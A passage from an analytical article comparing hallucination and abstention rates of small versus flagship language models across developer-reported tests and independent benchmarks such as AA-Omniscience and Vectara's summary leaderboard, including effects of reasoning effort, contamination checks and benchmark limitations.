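| o3-mini / o1 | 22% / 47% | 21% / 35% | 15% / 16% | 62% / 45% |
| o4-mini / o3 | 20% / 49% | 25% / 38% | 79% / 51% | 60% / 54% |
| GPT-5 mini / GPT-5 | 22% / 55% | 24% / 41% | 26% / 40% | 41% / 49% |
| GPT-5 nano / GPT-5 | 11% / 55% | 18% / 41% | 31% / 40% | 46% / 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.5 Pro | 28% / 55% | 25% / 39% | 69% / 44% | 53% / 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite / 2.5 Pro | 10% / 55% | 18% / 39% | 74% / 44% | 62% / 53% |

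The order of accuracy within every pair is the same in both sets of figures, but the gaps are smaller on AA-Omniscience. GPT-5 mini answered 40% as many questions correctly as GPT-5 in OpenAI's test and 59% as many on AA-Omniscience. Part of the reason may be that Artificial Analysis removed questions that were easy for leading models. This lowers the flagships' scores more than the small models', because the small models would have missed many of those questions anyway.

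The outside results and the developers' own results agree on which model gave more wrong answers in four of the six pairs. The clearest disagreement is over o3-mini, which gave slightly fewer wrong answers than o1 on PersonQA but many more on AA-Omniscience. When o3-mini lacked the right answer, it guessed 19% of the time on PersonQA and 79% of the time on AA-Omniscience, although only the AA-Omniscience prompt clearly favors declining to answer.

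A likely reason is that PersonQA asks only about people, and OpenAI trains its models to withhold some personal data. If o3-mini had declined because it was good at recognizing what it didn't know, it should also have declined many questions about law and engineering. Artificial Analysis ran it at high reasoning effort, which may also have contributed.

The other disagreement is over Gemini 2.5 Flash, which gave far more wrong answers than 2.5 Pro in Google's test, SimpleQA Verified, but about as many in the outside test, AA-Omniscience. Flash declined only 3% of the questions in Google's test, but about 22% of its replies in the outside test were abstentions or partially correct answers. The prompt that encourages abstention probably reduced its wrong answers there. A September 2025 preview of Flash responded much less to that prompt and answered 64% of the questions wrong, so its outside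 result looks more like Google's result for Flash.

The gap in wrong answers between o4-mini and o3 shrank from 28 points to about 7. At least half of the change comes from the smaller gap in accuracy, and the rest from o4-mini declining to answer somewhat more often than o3. Web search cannot explain any of these differences, because neither Artificial Analysis nor the developers allowed it in these tests.

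Browsing could matter for the newer OpenAI models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 in conversations that users had flagged. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026) found that Sol was slightly more accurate on AA-Omniscience but had a higher hallucination rate. Both findings can be true, because Sol could guess more often when it lacks an obscure fact and still make fewer mistakes in a typical conversation. The article's text does not report findings on this test for Terra or Luna.

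A model's tendency to decline to answer can also differ greatly between tests. On SimpleQA in 2024, Claude 3 Haiku guessed in only 21% of the cases where it lacked the right answer, one of the lowest rates in the paper. On AA-Omniscience the figure was 78%. GPT-4o guessed in 98% of such cases on SimpleQA, but on AA-Omniscience the figure was 59% for its August 2024 version and 38% for its November version. A model's hallucination rate on one test is therefore a poor predictor of its rate on another.

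### Reasoning effort and GPT-5 mini

OpenAI found that GPT-5 mini gives fewer wrong answers than GPT-5, but this depends on letting the smaller model reason. Artificial Analysis ran both models at several levels of reasoning effort, and at the lowest level GPT-5 mini gave more wrong answers than GPT-5.

| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, GPT-5 mini / GPT-5 | Error rate when not correct | Wrong-answer share |
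|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 18% / 28% | 88% / 86% | 72% / 62% |
| Medium | 22% / 39% | 42% / 80% | 33% / 49% |
| High | 24% / 41% | 54% / 82% | 41% / 49% |

With medium reasoning effort, mini declined far more questions than GPT-5 and gave only two thirds as many wrong answers. With minimal effort, it almost always guessed rather than declining, and because it also had less factual knowledge than GPT-5, it gave about 10 more wrong answers per 100 questions. This matters because many customers choose a small model for quick replies, and they have the most reason to turn reasoning down.

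Raising GPT-5 mini's reasoning effort from medium to high produced about 2 more right answers per 100 questions and 8 more wrong ones. Even a moderate penalty for errors would make medium the better setting.

Claude Haiku 4.5 hardly changed with extended thinking. Of the questions it did not answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 25% without extended thinking and 26% with it, while its accuracy rose from 14% to 17%. Extended thinking evidently did not affect how readily it declined to answer, at least on these questions.

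### Vectara's test of summaries

AA-Omniscience measures only recall. The best-known outside test of faithfulness is a leaderboard run by Vectara, which sells software that answers questions from a company's own documents. Each model summarizes a set of articles, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, estimates how many summaries contain claims the article does not support. Vectara says it keeps the articles in the current version private.

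The older version shows almost no difference between Google's small and large models. In the August 2025 table, Vectara (2025) gives a hallucination rate of 0.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.8% for the experimental Gemini 2.0 Pro. Their summaries were also similar in length, at about 65 and 62 words.

Vectara then switched to a harder set of more than 7,700 documents from fields such as law, medicine and finance. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a secondary account of the results, lists these rates:

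| Model | Tier | Hallucination rate in summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | Small | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Flagship | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Small | 9.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Flagship | 10.4% |

No two of these models come from the same release. The closest pair is GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5, which come from successive releases, and the small model's rate was about 40% lower. At a minimum, the figures show that a small model can be more faithful to a document than a flagship.

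They also contrast with Google's FACTS Grounding results, where GPT-5 mini was 11 points behind GPT-5. The models and the scoring both differ. Google fails an answer that is too vague to meet the user's request, whereas Vectara's rate counts only unsupported content. A short summary that stays close to the article's wording would do well with Vectara but might fail Google's test.

Vectara has a commercial interest in the subject, and its own model, Mockingbird-2-Echo, was fifth in the August 2025 table with a hallucination rate of 0.9%. Vectara uses the same automatic detector for every model, which makes the comparison consistent, but any systematic mistake by the detector affects the ranking. For example, a detector that tends to flag correct inferences as unsupported would penalize models that interpret a document instead of repeating it.

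### Tests of several sizes in one family

Commercial developers keep the sizes of their models secret, so the clearest evidence about size comes from open models. Artificial Analysis ran AA-Omniscience on seven sizes of Qwen3.5, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. The last column again excludes partially correct answers.

| Qwen3.5 parameters | Accuracy | Error rate when not correct | Error rate among attempts |
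|---|---|---|---|
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% | 66% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 85% | 72% |
| 35 billion | 20% | 84% | 77% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 80% | 75% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 82% | 83% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% | 84% |
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 37% | 97% |

The smaller the model, the less accurate it is and the larger the share of its answers that are wrong. The only exception is the 35-billion-parameter model, which uses just 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Small models have no such disadvantage on the error rate when not correct. The largest model has the worst rate and the smallest has by far the best, although 97% of the answers the smallest model gives are wrong.

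Jackson and colleagues found the same across open models in general. Larger models were more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates, and some small ones, such as Nvidia's 9-billion-parameter Nemotron Nano, had better net scores than models of similar or larger size. This agrees with Li's results on obscure facts.

*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) compares GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on questions where the evidence needed for an answer may be missing or contradictory. On a set of 50 items, an instruction to abstain alone brought both models' hallucination rate to 0%, but both also declined to answer 10% of the answerable items.

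GPT-4o guessed far more often on AA-Omniscience, although that test's prompt also encourages abstention. The study's task is probably easier because the model has to detect that evidence is missing from the material supplied, whereas a recall test requires it to judge whether its own memory is reliable. The study's 50 items are also too few to distinguish a rate of zero from one of a few percent.

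Lenz, a website that checks claims, quotes a multilingual study in which smaller language models hallucinated more than larger ones, and models supporting more languages had higher hallucination rates. The quoted passage doesn't show how the study treats abstentions, which could determine the result.

Some outside tests can show that a model still makes mistakes but are too small to show whether small or flagship models make more. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus asked many models for facts about just one person, himself. He counted no errors for GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or GPT-5 nano, and two for GPT-5.1, a newer flagship.

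### What a developer's choices can change

Developers choose which test, baseline, settings and models to report. Readers can use the outside figures to estimate how much each choice affects the results.

In the o3-mini card, OpenAI reported factual recall only on PersonQA, where the model made few errors. Its rate of wrong answers was four times as high on AA-Omniscience. Google designed both SimpleQA Verified and the FACTS suite, and Hacks/Hackers pointed out in *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* that Google's model led the FACTS ranking. The outside results partly answer the concern that Google's tests favor its models, since Gemini 3 Pro and 3 Flash also had the two highest net scores on AA-Omniscience in December 2025.

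Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite guessed in 82% of the cases where it lacked the right answer, and whether that is an improvement depends on the model it is compared with. It guessed less often than Gemini 3 Pro (91%), the model it came from, but far more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro (50%), the flagship on sale at the time. Its rate was also lower than that of the September preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash (89%) but higher than that of the earlier 2.5 Flash release (71%).

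The difference between GPT-5 mini's and GPT-5's hallucination rates depends on their reasoning effort settings. With both models at minimal effort, mini's rate is 2 percentage points higher than GPT-5's. With both at high effort, it is 28 points lower, and with mini at medium and GPT-5 at high, it is 40 points lower. All three comparisons use the same questions, grader and formula.

OpenAI did not report a hallucination rate for GPT-4.1 mini when it launched the model. On AA-Omniscience, GPT-4.1 mini answered 68% of the questions wrong, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1. A missing result does not always mean that the smaller model is weaker, though. Google did not compare Gemini 3 Flash's recall with 3 Pro's in its description of Flash, and there was hardly any difference between the two on the outside test.

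### Public questions in training data

If a test's questions and answers are public, a developer may include them in training data, deliberately or by accident. The model can then repeat memorized answers, and its score will overstate what it knows. Leaked questions would probably help a flagship more than a small model, because larger models store more of the facts that appear only a few times in training. That would make the accuracy gap between the two look wider than it is.

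However, leaks cannot have created the gap on SimpleQA. OpenAI published the questions in October 2024 with results for models it had already trained, and GPT-4o mini answered less than a quarter as many correctly as GPT-4o. The training data for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reportedly ends before then, but later stages of training could still have exposed these models to the questions.

AA-Omniscience allows a more direct check for contamination, because Artificial Analysis released 600 of the 6,000 questions and kept the rest private. It chose the public questions so that models would score about the same on them as on the full set, so training on them should raise a model's public score above its private one. In October 2026, almost a year after the release, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models on the revised test. The public net score was on average 0.2 points lower than the private one, and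 the two were almost perfectly correlated (r = 0.991). These results show no sign of widespread contamination, although an average could hide a small advantage for a few models.

AA-Omniscience's private questions also help check Google's gains on SimpleQA Verified, which is public. Gemini 3 Pro scored about 17 points higher than 2.5 Pro on both tests, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored roughly halfway between 2.5 Flash-Lite and 3 Pro on both. If memorized questions had produced most of the gains on the public test, the gains on AA-Omniscience should have been much smaller, so both models probably do recall more than their predecessors.

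### Limits of the outside tests

Artificial Analysis is independent of the developers but works with them. Google gave it access to Gemini 3 Flash before release, and it helped OpenAI evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna before they were released. It still published results unfavorable to both companies, reporting a 91% hallucination rate for 3 Flash and a higher rate for Sol than for GPT-5.5.

The test uses models related to the ones it evaluates. GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge could favor the GPT-5 family. A Gemini model grades every answer, chosen because it agreed with human grading better than three alternatives, including GPT-5. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources are American or British.

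A model can sometimes improve its results on both main measures of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test by declining to answer. A model that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models at launch. The hallucination rate is even easier to lower this way. In September 2026, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. A rate that low means the model almost never guesses, but it doesn't show that the model is a good source of facts.

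Outside testers also make mistakes. The March 2026 results page ranked the reasoning versions of Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.1 Opus first, with hallucination rates of 0%. Those zeros probably represent missing data, since Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the launch article, reported 48% for Opus 4.1. The same article gives Haiku 4.5's rate as 28% in one place and 26% in another. The revised test dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after October 2026 do not belong in one ranking.
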